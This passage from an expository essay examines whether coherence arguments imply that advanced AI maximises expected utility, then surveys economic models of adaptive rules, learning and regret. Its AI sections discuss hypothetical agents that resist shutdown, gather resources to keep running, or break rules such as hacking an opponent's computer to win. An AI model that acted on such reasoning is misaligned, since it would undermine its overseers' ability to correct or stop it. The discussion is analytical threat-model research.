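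Other critics asked for a realistic example of a capable system with incomplete preferences, and a committee in which every member has a veto is one. The robot behaves like a committee of a parcels manager and a cleaning manager, who agree to a change only if neither loses by it. Comparing every pair of options also takes computation, so a capable system might not compare them all.

The robot's choices cause a more serious problem when they add up over time. Suppose it exchanges A for B on Monday, then starts Tuesday with B and exchanges it for A−. Over the two days it delivers 15 parcels and cleans 13 rooms. If it had kept A on Monday and B on Tuesday, it would have cleaned as many rooms and delivered 16 parcels. It loses a parcel because it gave up 4 parcels for 3 rooms on Monday, then gave up 3 rooms for only 3 parcels on Tuesday. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of someone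 who trades apples and oranges at inconsistent rates and ends up with less fruit.

The robot can avoid this loss by applying its rule to two-day totals, which leads it to keep B on Tuesday. But the more days it adds together, the more closely its trades have to follow a consistent exchange rate between parcels and rooms, as a maximiser's would. Incomplete preferences still leave it free to choose among many rates. The rule also requires memory, so a frozen language model that starts each conversation with an empty context can't apply it across conversations.

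Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds when preferences are just dispositions to choose, although he does not argue for this in detail. He sees a different gap in the first premise, because nobody has constructed a money pump for continuity. Suppose a robot will pay a penny to avoid any risk of injuring someone, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a trillion. No utility function with finite values fits this robot, since avoiding a small enough risk would be worth less than a penny. The robot may pay a great deal for very little safety, but it gets some safety each time, so it never suffers a sure loss. Agents can therefore violate continuity without being exploitable, even if their preferences are complete.

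### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Omohundro argued that markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them if this did not take too many resources. Yudkowsky made a more limited claim in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. He expected strong and general optimisation to eliminate inconsistencies that humans could predict. An AI might still have inconsistencies too subtle for people to find, but they could not predict its behaviour better than by assuming it was consistent. He gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's future would have undergone such optimisation.

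Bales agrees that developers, competition and AI-assisted research will all push systems towards competence, but he doubts that this will make them fully unexploitable. Company boards face strong competition and still often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose three members rank options X, Y and Z as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
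| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards presumably keep majority voting because such cycles rarely do them much harm, or because voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. An intelligent agent makes finer distinctions between options, which gives it more opportunities to be inconsistent.

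Inconsistent preferences make an agent exploitable, but this harms the agent only if somebody knows about the inconsistency, has the right things to trade and exploits it. People usually take advantage of one another through fraud, threats or better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against these. A trading AI might gain more from learning about the stock market than from removing a cycle in its preferences that nobody has discovered.

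Removing inconsistencies also has drawbacks. Computing the best act is infeasible if the agent describes the world in enough detail, and coarser descriptions leave out things that matter. An AI might also have reasons to keep cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor consistent, it must change at least one of these preferences. If it makes the successor prefer A to C, the successor would pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI regards as paying for something worse.

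Bales therefore expects advanced AI to approximate an unexploitable agent, most closely in situations that it often encounters or where somebody is likely to exploit it. He notes that because current methods optimise AI in a training environment, the approximation might hold mainly in similar environments. A policy could then approximate a maximiser well in training but poorly after a distribution shift. This limits the argument's use for predicting behaviour in new conditions, even if the pressure to be consistent is strong.

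### Every policy maximises something

In 2018 Shah challenged the step from maximising expected utility to having dangerous goals. Take any policy π that picks one action in each situation, and let h be the history of what the agent has observed and done so far. For each possible next action a, define

U(h, a) = 1 if a is the action π would take after h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π scores 1 at every step. If the number of steps is fixed, no policy can score more, so π maximises expected utility whatever actions it takes. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. It has no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown unless the twitching involves doing so.

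However, the number of steps might depend on what the agent does. A robot with a low battery could then score more in total by stopping to recharge and twitching for longer afterwards, which would give it a reason to keep itself running. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction suggested giving the agent a score of 0 at every step after it takes an action that π would not, so that the robot gains nothing by recharging.

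The same trick can explain away a money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot and a third to get back an apple. Some utility function over dated outcomes fits all these choices, even though the agent's preferences look circular, because the agent might value a banana most at the first exchange, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third.

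Shah's function can't be used to predict what an agent will do unless its policy is already known. The route follower always leaves the loading bay and takes the second left, so the function assigns 1 to taking the second left. If the owner moves the charger, the function still assigns 1 to driving to the old spot, so calling this robot an expected-utility maximiser adds nothing to the description of its route.

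### Putting content back

One way to restore content is to let utilities depend only on outcomes. If only the fruit trader's final fruit and money matter, the trader has wasted three pence. Yudkowsky's examples specify what the agent cares about. A hospital administrator, for instance, wants to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator funds the transplant and turns down the machine, reversing those decisions would save two more lives and $900,000. The original choice is clearly a mistake, but only because the example specifies the administrator's goal.

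Consistency alone doesn't give an AI that kind of goal. Omohundro's argument assumes one, because he defines an intelligent system as one that acts to accomplish some goal. The chess robot then resists shutdown because its goal is to win games and it can predict that it can't win while switched off.

Another way is to consider only simple utility functions. The description "it twitches again" predicts the twitching robot's behaviour as well as any calculation of its expected utility, and is much shorter. For a strong chess program, the short description "it tries to win" helps predict its moves in positions it has never faced. A simple utility function can therefore help predict behaviour in new situations from behaviour in old ones, which Shah's function cannot. Bales regards simplicity as one plausible restriction, perhaps because simple functions are easier to compute. But he points out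 that once researchers know enough about an AI's likely goals to restrict its utility function, that knowledge may be more useful for predicting its behaviour than the mathematics of expected utility.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, but argues that coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. An agent's actual preferences may conflict even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits everything it does.

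She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both couples are behaving identically, but the second has a reason to resolve the disagreement and drive off. So knowing about an internal conflict can let us predict a change that past behaviour does not reveal.

Grace also describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting a membership valid only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. This exact sequence maximises some utility function. But if the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, it has wasted $1 a week by its own standards, and has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

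Pressure to correct such waste can come from the agent, from the people or processes that create it, or from competition with more consistent agents. Grace expects corrections to stay close to the agent's original preferences. An agent that values a red ball at anything from 10 to 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. It would then pursue balls more effectively, because it would no longer undo its own work. On this view, agents that already care about outcomes tend to become more goal-directed as they become more consistent.

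She doesn't claim that the pressure always succeeds. Humans have faced it for hundreds of thousands of years and still make the Allais choices. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also points out that the arguments apply only to agents with preferences that their own choices might thwart. The route follower has no such preferences, so it has no internal conflict to resolve. Its owner might still retrain it after finding it at an empty charging spot, but that pressure comes from the owner's preferences. A frozen policy can't revise its own weights in response to either kind of pressure.

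### Utilities over actions and bounded tasks

According to a more recent argument, useful AI will be hard to exploit and may maximise expected utility, but this does not make it dangerous. Utilities can depend on what an agent does as well as on the resulting state of the world. For example, one trading program might assign utility only to profit. A second could assign utility 1 to copying the first whenever the first program's trade is legal, and to making no trade whenever that trade is illegal. The second program is a consistent maximiser, but it won't break the law for profit. Its designers would have to ensure that these utilities did not add up over time, or it could gain utility by keeping itself switched on.

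An agent can also be consistent within a limited task. Existing chess programs play far better than any human, but they choose only among legal moves and don't try to hack the opponent's computer, even where this might win the game. Omohundro's chess robot would do so because it chooses from a much wider range of actions and its goal is to win games in the world at large. Bales makes a similar distinction based on the scope of the utility function. A utility function that adds 1 for every chess game won, at any time and place, gives an agent reasons to survive and gather resources that a function limited to the current game might not.

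Yudkowsky replied to Shah that if a training environment grades later outcomes, strategies that keep returning to where they started will score badly, and the agents that emerge will behave as though they rank outcomes consistently. Outcomes are often easier to grade than actions. A trading firm knows its profit every day, whereas a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers who want systems to complete long tasks therefore have a reason to reward results, which may favour policies with preferences about the world.

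Developers also have reason to limit an agent's actions, because one that breaks rules to get results can harm its owners. They could train one system to get results and a second to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. This might roughly double the cost of training, and it wouldn't help if the first system were already dangerous. They could also have an overseer grade individual actions, though people may struggle to judge the actions of a system more capable than they are. How far training on outcomes produces goals about outcomes depends on what training reinforces, which we can't deduce from theorems about consistent choice.

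### The version that survives

The original argument fails as a proof. Agents can avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility over outcomes, and advanced AI may tolerate some exploitable preferences. Also, any behaviour is compatible with maximising some utility function.

A weaker, conditional version is much more plausible. If an AI has preferences about outcomes, and if its inconsistencies cause losses that it, its developers or its competitors can detect and correct, then its choices will tend to become more like those of an expected-utility maximiser. The effect should be strongest where those losses occur, which for a trained policy is mainly in training. This gives some reason to expect capable agents to waste less effort on conflicting aims, but we can't infer from it what they will aim at.

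Training would penalise the delivery robot for driving back and forth without ever reaching the charger. The charge maximiser, the door maximiser and the route follower all avoid that waste, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them. To predict that the robot will seek out a charger that its owner has moved, or resist being switched off, researchers need evidence that it has a goal about the world and of how far that goal extends beyond the trips it was trained on.

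## Adaptive decision rules in economics

The delivery robot's route follower earns its reward without having a goal about the world, and economists have long modelled people and firms as behaving the same way. In these models an agent follows decision rules, and which rules it keeps depends on experience, competition or imitation. Economists built these models because real people can't do the calculations that full optimisation requires.

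### Satisficing

Herbert Simon began work on adaptive decision rules in the 1950s. In *Rationality in Psychology and Economics* (1986), he wrote that decision makers have severely limited knowledge and computing power. His alternative to maximising was satisficing, which *Adaptive Heuristics in Macroeconomics* (Hommes, 2025) describes as aiming for a good enough solution instead of the best one. A satisficer looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets an aspiration level. The level rises when good options turn up easily and falls when none turns up.

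Suppose a dealer has one used car to sell and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere from £2,000 to £3,000. An offer lapses if the dealer refuses it, and each extra day costs £20. A satisficing dealer takes the first offer of at least £2,800, because that has been a good price in the past.

A maximising dealer would calculate the best threshold, R. The next offer exceeds R with probability (3000 − R)/1000, and when it does, it exceeds R by (3000 − R)/2 on average. Waiting another day pays as long as the product of these two numbers is more than £20, so the best threshold satisfies

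(3000 − R)² / 2000 = 20, which gives R = 2800.

The two dealers accept and refuse the same offers. If a shortage then raises offers to between £2,500 and £3,500, a maximiser who knows this raises the threshold to £3,300 at once. The satisficer at first still accepts any offer of at least £2,800. Seven offers in ten now meet that threshold, compared with two in ten before, and these easy sales gradually raise the aspiration level.

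Satisficing can also be the better method when thinking takes time and effort. Economists often argue that people must take every opportunity for gain, since nobody would leave a $20 bill lying on the pavement. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, replies that the bill may lie in one of hundreds of cracks, and that finding the right one may require working through a complicated set of clues, in which case a sensible person might not look for it.

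### The as-if defence and Winter's objection

Many economists accepted that people don't calculate like this but kept the maximising model anyway. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition can take the place of calculation, because firms that happen to do profitable things survive and others copy them. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, so it is enough if firms behave as if they maximised profit. He and Leonard Savage had earlier compared such agents to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew the laws of physics.

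Whether people behave this way depends on the circumstances. Conlisk imagines a beginner at billiards taking a first shot in poor light, on a warped and moving table, while friends and relatives guide the cue. A young person planning a whole working life gets no practice and may resemble the beginner more than the expert.

Sidney Winter, an economist who studied how firms evolve, raised a different objection in 1964. Competition selects among firms' decision rules but tests them only in the conditions that occur. A firm's survival is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in other conditions.

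Suppose a town has only one bakery. A loaf costs 2 to make, and at a price of p the bakery sells 27,000/p³ loaves a week. Its profit is (p − 2) × 27,000/p³, which is highest when p = 3. The owner has never estimated demand and simply adds 50% to the cost of a loaf, which also gives a price of 3. If every town has similar demand, bakeries with much higher or lower mark-ups earn less and are more likely to close, so after some years most of the survivors will price as if they maximised profit.

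Customers then become less sensitive to price, and weekly sales change to 9,000/p².

| Weekly sales | Profit at a price of 3 | Profit at a price of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000/p³ | 1,000 | 844 |
| 9,000/p² | 1,000 | 1,125 |

The best price is now 4, but the bakery still charges 3. It sells 1,000 loaves and earns 1,000, as before, so its accounts look the same. If demand had stayed the same and the cost of a loaf had risen to 3, adding 50% would have given the best price, 4.5. Past selection has produced a rule that adjusts correctly to a change in cost but not to this change in demand, and the bakery can't tell from its profits so far which changes the rule handles.

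Even in familiar conditions, selection may not favour the best rule. In the formal models that Conlisk reviews, firms that don't optimise survive in some circumstances and fail in others. A rule of thumb that takes little effort can outlast a more laborious calculation that gives slightly better answers. Where a product becomes more attractive as more people buy it, any brand can dominate the market, whatever its quality. Selection is weaker still for individuals because, as Conlisk points out, firms fail for lack of profit, but people seldom die from failing to optimise.

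### Lucas: optimisation as a resting point

Robert Lucas was a leading advocate of maximising models in macroeconomics, yet he gave them an adaptive foundation. *Adaptive Behavior and Economic Theory* (Lucas, 1986) treats a person as a collection of decision rules and preferences for judging their outcomes. People try new rules and drop the ones that give worse results. According to Zeckhauser (1986), in *Comments*, Lucas conceded that economic theory has no useful model of this process. Lucas saw economics as the study of "decision rules that are steady states of some adaptive process". People have found that these rules work over a range of situations, so further experience hardly changes them.

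The Q-learning robot shows why this is a useful shortcut. After enough trips, its stored numbers may settle at accurate values, and it then takes the best route. Someone can then predict that route by calculating the best one, without tracing the thousands of updates that led to it. The same calculation would predict the robot's route badly during the first few trips.

On this view, economic theory should predict well where people have met a kind of situation often enough to stop revising their rules, and poorly where the situation is new or people are still learning. It is more likely to predict well under the conditions that Conlisk lists as helping people learn: worthwhile rewards, repeated practice, little effort per decision, good feedback, unchanging circumstances and a simple context.

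Lucas tested his view using the quantity theory of money, which says that prices rise in proportion to the money supply. The theory fitted his data well under ordinary conditions, but he accepted that it may fail during hyperinflations, when conditions change too fast for rules to settle. He counted both as support because his view predicted them. Zeckhauser found the data convincing but pointed out that people with the same motives and limited rationality might have produced the same pattern. The result is therefore consistent with Lucas's account but does not show that anyone had reached an optimum.

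Lucas also cited experiments in which pigeons, pecking for food at different "prices", gradually came to satisfy a basic consistency condition on purchases. Zeckhauser doubted that this implied much about humans, whose environment is richer and changes faster. He expected maximising models to do best where situations recur, the options are clear and other people can profit from mistakes. For example, a competitor can take customers from a shop that sets foolish prices. But many of his Harvard colleagues had never spent an hour choosing among retirement plans, and no competitor could make money by choosing better for them.

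Experimental markets provide some support for this division. Smith (1991), in *Rational Choice*, concluded that standard theory is a correct first approximation to motivated behaviour in these markets, but leaves out how behaviour converges over time and the effort of making decisions. Both omissions matter most before people reach Lucas's steady state.

### Aumann: the best act or the best rule

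Lucas's rules are good over a range of situations, which leaves room for them to be bad in a particular one. The game theorist Robert Aumann built a theory of rationality around this gap. Aumann (2008), in *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, distinguished an act-rational agent, which picks the best act in each situation, from a rule-rational agent, which follows the rule that does best across a whole class of situations. If f(s) is how often situation s occurs and r(s) is what rule r does there, the rule-rational agent follows the available rule with the highest

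Σₛ f(s) · u(r(s), s).

Aumann gave the lighthearted example of his fellow Nobel laureate Reinhard Selten, who always carried an umbrella, even in the Negev desert in summer. Suppose that Selten, like the walker in the earlier umbrella example, assigns a utility of 5 to carrying an umbrella, 10 to staying dry without one and 0 to getting wet. He spends 90 days at home, where the chance of rain is 0.6, and 10 days in the desert, where it never rains.

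| Policy | Utility per day at home | Utility per day in the desert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Never carry it | 4 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Decide separately each day | 5 | 10 | 5.5 |

If he must choose between "always" and "never", "always" is better, even though it is wrong every day he is in the desert. Deciding each day would gain him 0.5 a day on average, so the simple rule is better if the time and bother of deciding outweigh that gain. Aumann fastened his seat belt to drive around the block for the same reason.

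People rarely choose their rules so deliberately. Aumann thought most rules come from evolution, learning or copying, and illustrated this with an experiment that the entomologist Andreas Bertsch ran around 1985. Bertsch released young bees into a field of blue and yellow artificial flowers, with nectar only in the blue ones. After a few weeks he moved the nectar to the yellow ones. The bees kept visiting the blue flowers, never tried a yellow one and starved.

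Aumann's explanation was that bees can learn which flowers to visit only early in life. In a natural field, flowers that gave nectar in the second week still give it later, so natural selection did not favour bees that could adjust to a switch. Aumann marked the experiment as unpublished in his slides for a talk with the same title, so it is better treated as an illustration of his idea than as evidence about bees.

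His main human example was the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues first ran around 1981. One student proposed how to divide 100 German marks with another, whom they couldn't see and would never deal with again. If the second student refused, neither got anything. Students did refuse offers of 20 marks, even though refusing gained them nothing, and most proposers offered 35 or more.

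Aumann suggested that the responders were following the rule "don't let people kick you in the stomach". In ordinary life, people who accept bad treatment get a reputation for it, so refusing is usually in their interest. Pride and anger lead people to follow the rule without calculating, even in a laboratory where reputation is irrelevant. Aumann did not recommend the rule, and he would have advised the student to take the 20 marks.

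As with the Allais choices, a fuller description of the outcomes makes the refusal consistent with maximising, because accepting an insult may feel worse than losing 20 marks. Aumann's account also explains where the pride came from and why it persists where it brings no material benefit. Alvin Roth and colleagues found in 1991 that responders in Israel and Japan accepted substantially lower offers than those in Slovenia and the United States, which suggests that culture as well as evolution shapes the rule.

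Following a rule can earn more than choosing the best act every time if other people can see the rule. In *Rule Rationality*, Heller and Winter (2015) give the example of two players who face one of two games with equal probability. Each player either cooperates or defects.

| Outcome for one player | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 9 |
| Only this player defects | 9.5 | 8.5 |
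| Only this player cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

In Game 1, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so act-rational players both defect and get 1. In Game 2 they can both cooperate and get 9, so their average across the two games is at most 5. Suppose instead that both players treat the games as the same and cooperate in both, but defect in both if they see the other player telling the games apart. Each then gets 9. If one player starts to distinguish the games, the other defects in both, and the first player gets 1. A player who still treats the games alike but always defects averages (9.5 + 8.5)/2 = 9, which is no improvement. The advantage disappears if neither player can observe how the other groups the games, because each can then defect in Game 1 without the other responding.

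### Learning from rewards: the Roth-Erev model

Aumann's theory identifies which rules should last, but doesn't specify how a person acquires one. In the 1990s Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed a simple learning rule for players of repeated games. A player has a propensity q for each action, a number that measures how strongly past rewards support it. The player chooses at random, with probabilities in proportion to the propensities:

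P(action j) = qⱼ / (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ).

After each round, the player adds the reward to the propensity of the chosen action and leaves the other propensities unchanged. The reward is the payoff minus the lowest payoff possible in the game, so it is never negative. The player does not need beliefs about the opponent or knowledge of the rules of the game.

Suppose a player has two actions, A and B, and starts with a propensity of 5 for each. The reward for each action varies with what the opponent does.

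| Round | Propensities (A, B) | Probabilities (A, B) | Action taken | Reward | New propensities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 0.50, 0.50 | A | 5 | 10, 5 |
| 2 | 10, 5 | 0.67, 0.33 | B | 1 | 10, 6 |
| 3 | 10, 6 | 0.625, 0.375 | A | 4 | 14, 6 |

The player enters round 4 with a 0.70 probability of choosing A. In round 2, B became more likely even though it earned only 1, because every positive reward strengthens the action that preceded it. A becomes more likely than B only because it earns more each time, which leads the player to choose it more often.

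Learning also slows with experience. The first reward of 5 raised the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.67, but once the propensities have grown to 700 and 300, a reward of 5 for B raises its probability only from 0.300 to 0.303. Erev and Roth therefore added forgetting, which shrinks every propensity by a fixed percentage each round. If forgetting removes 10% each round and has kept the propensities at 28 and 12, the same reward raises the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.39. They also added experimentation, which gives a small share of each reward to actions the player did not take, so that no action disappears completely.

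In 1998 Erev and Roth compared the model with experimental data. They collected every experiment they could find that had at least 100 rounds and a single equilibrium in mixed strategies, and ran a new one. In such an equilibrium, each player randomises with particular probabilities, and neither can gain by changing theirs. They simulated each experiment with parameters estimated from the others, to avoid fitting the model to the data it was meant to predict. Even a version with a single adjustable parameter predicted play better than the equilibrium, and adding forgetting and experimentation improved the predictions further.

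A rival to reinforcement learning, in which players form beliefs about their opponents from past play and tend to choose good replies, also fits the data better than immediate equilibrium does. The data therefore favour gradual learning, but they leave open whether players reinforce actions or update beliefs. Hommes classes both reinforcement learning and regret matching, a rule with a mathematical guarantee about long-run regret, as simple procedures that aim at better payoffs without being fully rational.

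An earlier study by Roth and Erev (1995) explains why refusals persist in the ultimatum game by how fast each side learns. When a responder refuses 10 marks out of 100, the responder loses 10 and the proposer loses 90. Proposers therefore learn to avoid low offers much faster than responders learn to accept them, and low offers can become rare before responders have learned anything. In simulations that began from people's early choices, play stayed far from the equilibrium prediction of tiny offers for a long time, whereas the same learning rule moved quickly towards equilibrium in a market game. The initial tendency to refuse still needs an explanation such as Aumann's.

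### Least-squares learning

The Roth-Erev player learns which actions have high payoffs. In macroeconomics, the agents usually learn to forecast instead, and then choose the best action given their forecasts. The standard assumption was rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts are the best possible given their information. QuantEcon's *Expectations and Behavior* points out that this typically credits people in a model with more knowledge of the economy than the economists studying it have. Adaptive learning assumes that people know no more than the economists do. People in these models estimate a statistical relationship from past data, use it to forecast, and re-estimate it as new data arrive.

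Evans and McGough (2020), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, introduce the method with farmers who must decide how much to plant before they know the price. If they expect a high price they plant more, and the larger crop lowers the price. Suppose that

price = 22 − 1.2 × forecast.

If all the farmers forecast a price of 10, the price will be 10, so 10 is the rational expectation. But it is the best forecast only if everyone makes it. If the other farmers all expect 11.2, the price will be 8.56, and a lone farmer who forecasts 10 will be wrong.

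Least squares chooses the estimate that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible. When farmers have nothing but past prices to go on and assume a constant average, this estimate is simply the mean of those prices. They can update it without storing the whole record:

new mean = old mean + (1/t) × (latest price − old mean),

where t is the number of prices so far. This has the same form as the Q-learning update, with a learning rate that shrinks over time. The table compares farmers who forecast in this way with farmers who expect the last price to repeat itself. Both start with a forecast of 9.

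| Season | Forecast from last price | Resulting price | Forecast from mean price | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 11.20 | 9.00 | 11.20 |
| 2 | 11.20 | 8.56 | 11.20 | 8.56 |
| 3 | 8.56 | 11.73 | 9.88 | 10.14 |
| 4 | 11.73 | 7.93 | 9.97 | 10.04 |

Farmers' forecasts swing further from 10 each season if they use the last price, but approach 10 if they use the mean of past prices. In a richer version, farmers regress the price on something they can observe, such as fuel costs, and update the slope as well as the average.

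Convergence depends on how forecasts affect prices. QuantEcon's *Adaptation in Artificial Economies* sets out a model by Margaret Bray in which least-squares learning reaches rational expectations only if the coefficient on the forecast is below 1. The farmers' coefficient of −1.2 meets this condition. In a speculative market, high forecasts can raise prices. If price = −2 + 1.2 × forecast, the rational expectation is again 10, but a forecast of 11 produces a price of 11.2, and a forecast of 11.2 then produces 11.44. The mean keeps moving away from 10 because each forecast error produces a price even further from 10 in the same direction.

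Even when learning converges, the farmers' method is flawed until they have nearly stopped learning. They treat past prices as draws from a fixed distribution, but the distribution keeps shifting as they revise their forecasts. Convergence also requires the market itself to stay the same, and a new policy can change what the farmers need to learn. This was the concern behind Lucas's 1976 critique of policy evaluation.

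Lucas wanted experiments to settle which equilibria people can learn to reach. In the experiments that Hommes describes, volunteers forecast the price in a market like the farmers' without knowing its equations. When the market was stable enough for prices to converge even if everyone forecast a repeat of the last price, prices settled near the rational-expectations level. In a less stable market, the average price was close to that level, and the volunteers avoided the predictable up-and-down errors that come from forecasting the last price. But prices fluctuated far more than rational expectations would imply, so the volunteers had not reached the equilibrium.

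Theoretical results also depend on the details of the learning rule. Lucas suggested in 1978 that a crude use of hindsight would bring investors close to rational expectations if the environment was reasonably stable. *Complex Dynamics in Equilibrium Asset Pricing Models with Boundedly Rational, Heterogeneous Agents* (Beaumont, Guan and Kercheval, 2013) tested this in a two-investor version of Lucas's asset market. The investors chose the best portfolio given their forecasts and revised those forecasts at a constant rate. They converged to equilibrium if they were risk-averse enough. If they were less risk-averse and their revisions were not too small, prices could cycle or become chaotic.

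These investors combine the two models of choice, because they maximise a fixed utility function but form their beliefs with a learning rule that worked on past data. When conditions change, such an agent can keep its goal and still act badly, because its forecasts still fit the old conditions.

### Good on average, wrong in an unusual case

All these processes select rules by their results in situations that have already occurred, so frequent situations count most. Suppose a rule earns 10 in 999 situations out of 1,000 and loses 500 in the other one. Its average is 9.49, which is higher than that of a cautious rule that always earns 9. Over 200 independent trials, there is an 82% chance that the loss never occurs and the first rule has a perfect record. Learning or competition would favour the first rule on either its long-run average or a perfect record. If the rare situation later becomes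 common, that rule will do much worse than the cautious one.

A rule's past success also doesn't show which other situations it applies to. Zeckhauser called this the problem of defining "alikeness classes", groups of situations that call for the same behaviour. He gave the example of a professor who could have negotiated his salary but accepted the dean's offer, as a shopper accepts the price on a label. Accepting the stated price works well in shops, but that doesn't establish that a salary offer is the same kind of situation.

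Like the delivery robot's three policies, different pricing rules can produce the same record. If a loaf has always cost 2 to make, a bakery that always charges 3 and a bakery that adds 50% to its costs have earned the same profit on every loaf. When the cost rises to 3, the first bakery earns nothing, while the second raises its price to 4.5.

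## What consistency means for an agent that learns

The axioms of expected utility assume that an agent makes all its choices with the same beliefs and preferences. A learner's choices rarely satisfy them, because it does one thing early on and another later. A farmer who plants a lot one season and little the next, at the same costs, may have revised a forecast. The standards for adaptive rule-following therefore apply to a whole sequence of decisions. They compare the agent's payoff over time with what it could have obtained some other way, and they allow individual mistakes if the average loss is small enough.

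### Regret against the best fixed rule

Suppose an agent has N decision rules and follows one of them in each of T rounds. In round t, rule i earns a reward rₜ(i) between 0 and 1, and the agent picks that rule with probability pₜ(i). The agent's regret is the total reward of the best single rule minus the agent's own expected total:

Regret = maxᵢ Σₜ rₜ(i) − Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i) rₜ(i)

The agent can't know in advance which rule will turn out best. It satisfies the no-regret condition if its average regret per round falls to zero or below as T grows, whatever rewards the rules earn. James Hannan proved in 1957 that some procedures achieve this, as Hart and Mas-Colell recount in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. The condition doesn't restrict any particular choice, so an agent could follow the worst rule for its first thousand rounds and still satisfy it.

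### Multiplicative weights

The best-known no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. Each rule starts with a weight of 1. The agent picks each rule with probability proportional to its weight, and after each round it multiplies every rule's weight by e^(ηr), where r is the reward that rule earned or would have earned. The learning rate η controls how strongly each round's rewards change the weights. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) writes the same update in terms of losses and allows unequal starting weights.

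Suppose the delivery robot chooses between the corridor and the canteen, and a route earns 1 on a trip if it is clear and 0 if it isn't. Sensors report on both routes after each trip, and η is 0.5.

| Trip | Probability of corridor | Corridor's reward | Canteen's reward | Robot's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
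| 4 | 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |

The robot expects to earn 2 in total. The corridor would have earned 3, so the robot's regret is 1.

A short proof limits how large the regret can get. If the best rule earns G in total, its final weight is e^(ηG), and the sum of all the weights is at least that large. The sum starts at N, and in a round where the agent's expected reward is g it grows by a factor of at most e^(ηg + η²/8). Combining these facts over T rounds and taking logarithms gives

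Regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the cost of learning too slowly and the second is the cost of reacting too strongly to single rounds. They are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the smallest bound:

Regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2).

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this theorem from a 2006 book by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. With 10 rules and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or 0.011 a round. With 1,000 rules, it rises only to 186. The bound holds even if the rewards follow no pattern or are set by an opponent who knows the algorithm, provided the opponent can't predict the agent's random draws. According to *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022), no algorithm can do appreciably better when the numbers of rules and rounds are both large, although better guarantees may be possible for a small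 number of rules.

### Regret matching

Regret matching, Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure for repeated games, makes a narrower comparison. A player whose last action was j calculates how much more it would have earned per round, averaged over all rounds so far, if it had played k every time it played j and everyone else's moves had stayed the same. If this number is positive, it is the regret R(j, k), and the player switches to k with probability R(j, k)/μ. The constant μ is large enough to leave some chance of repeating j. Suppose a player has gone left in 60 of 100 rounds, and going right in those 60 would have earned 12 more in total. The regret is 12/100 = 0.12, so with μ = 3 a player who has just gone left goes right next time with probability 0.04.

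The player has no beliefs about the others and doesn't look for the best reply to them. Yet if everyone plays this way, the frequencies of the combinations of actions converge, with probability one, to the set of correlated equilibria. Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A referee draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only that player's part. The referee's probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey. A traffic light acts as the referee for two drivers at a crossing, since each does best to go on green and stop on red if the other obeys the light.

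Hart and Mas-Colell proved that long-run play approaches this set if and only if all these regrets vanish for every player. An observer who saw only the long-run frequencies could therefore describe each player as a maximiser responding to a signal, although no player computes a best response. The guarantee for the simple procedure depends on how the others play, because an opponent who knows the procedure can keep a player's regrets positive. A more elaborate version drives a player's regrets to zero against any opponent. Their paper *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* extends the convergence result to players who, like those in the Roth-Erev model, know only their own actions and the payoffs they receive.

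### When the best rule changes

Low regret can conceal very poor performance. Suppose an agent has two rules and uses multiplicative weights for 10,000 rounds. The old rule pays 1 and the new rule pays 0 for the first 5,000 rounds, after which they swap. The best learning rate for two rules and 10,000 rounds is η = 0.0235, and the agent's probability of picking the new rule is

1 / (1 + e^(ηD)),

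where D is the old rule's lead in total reward.

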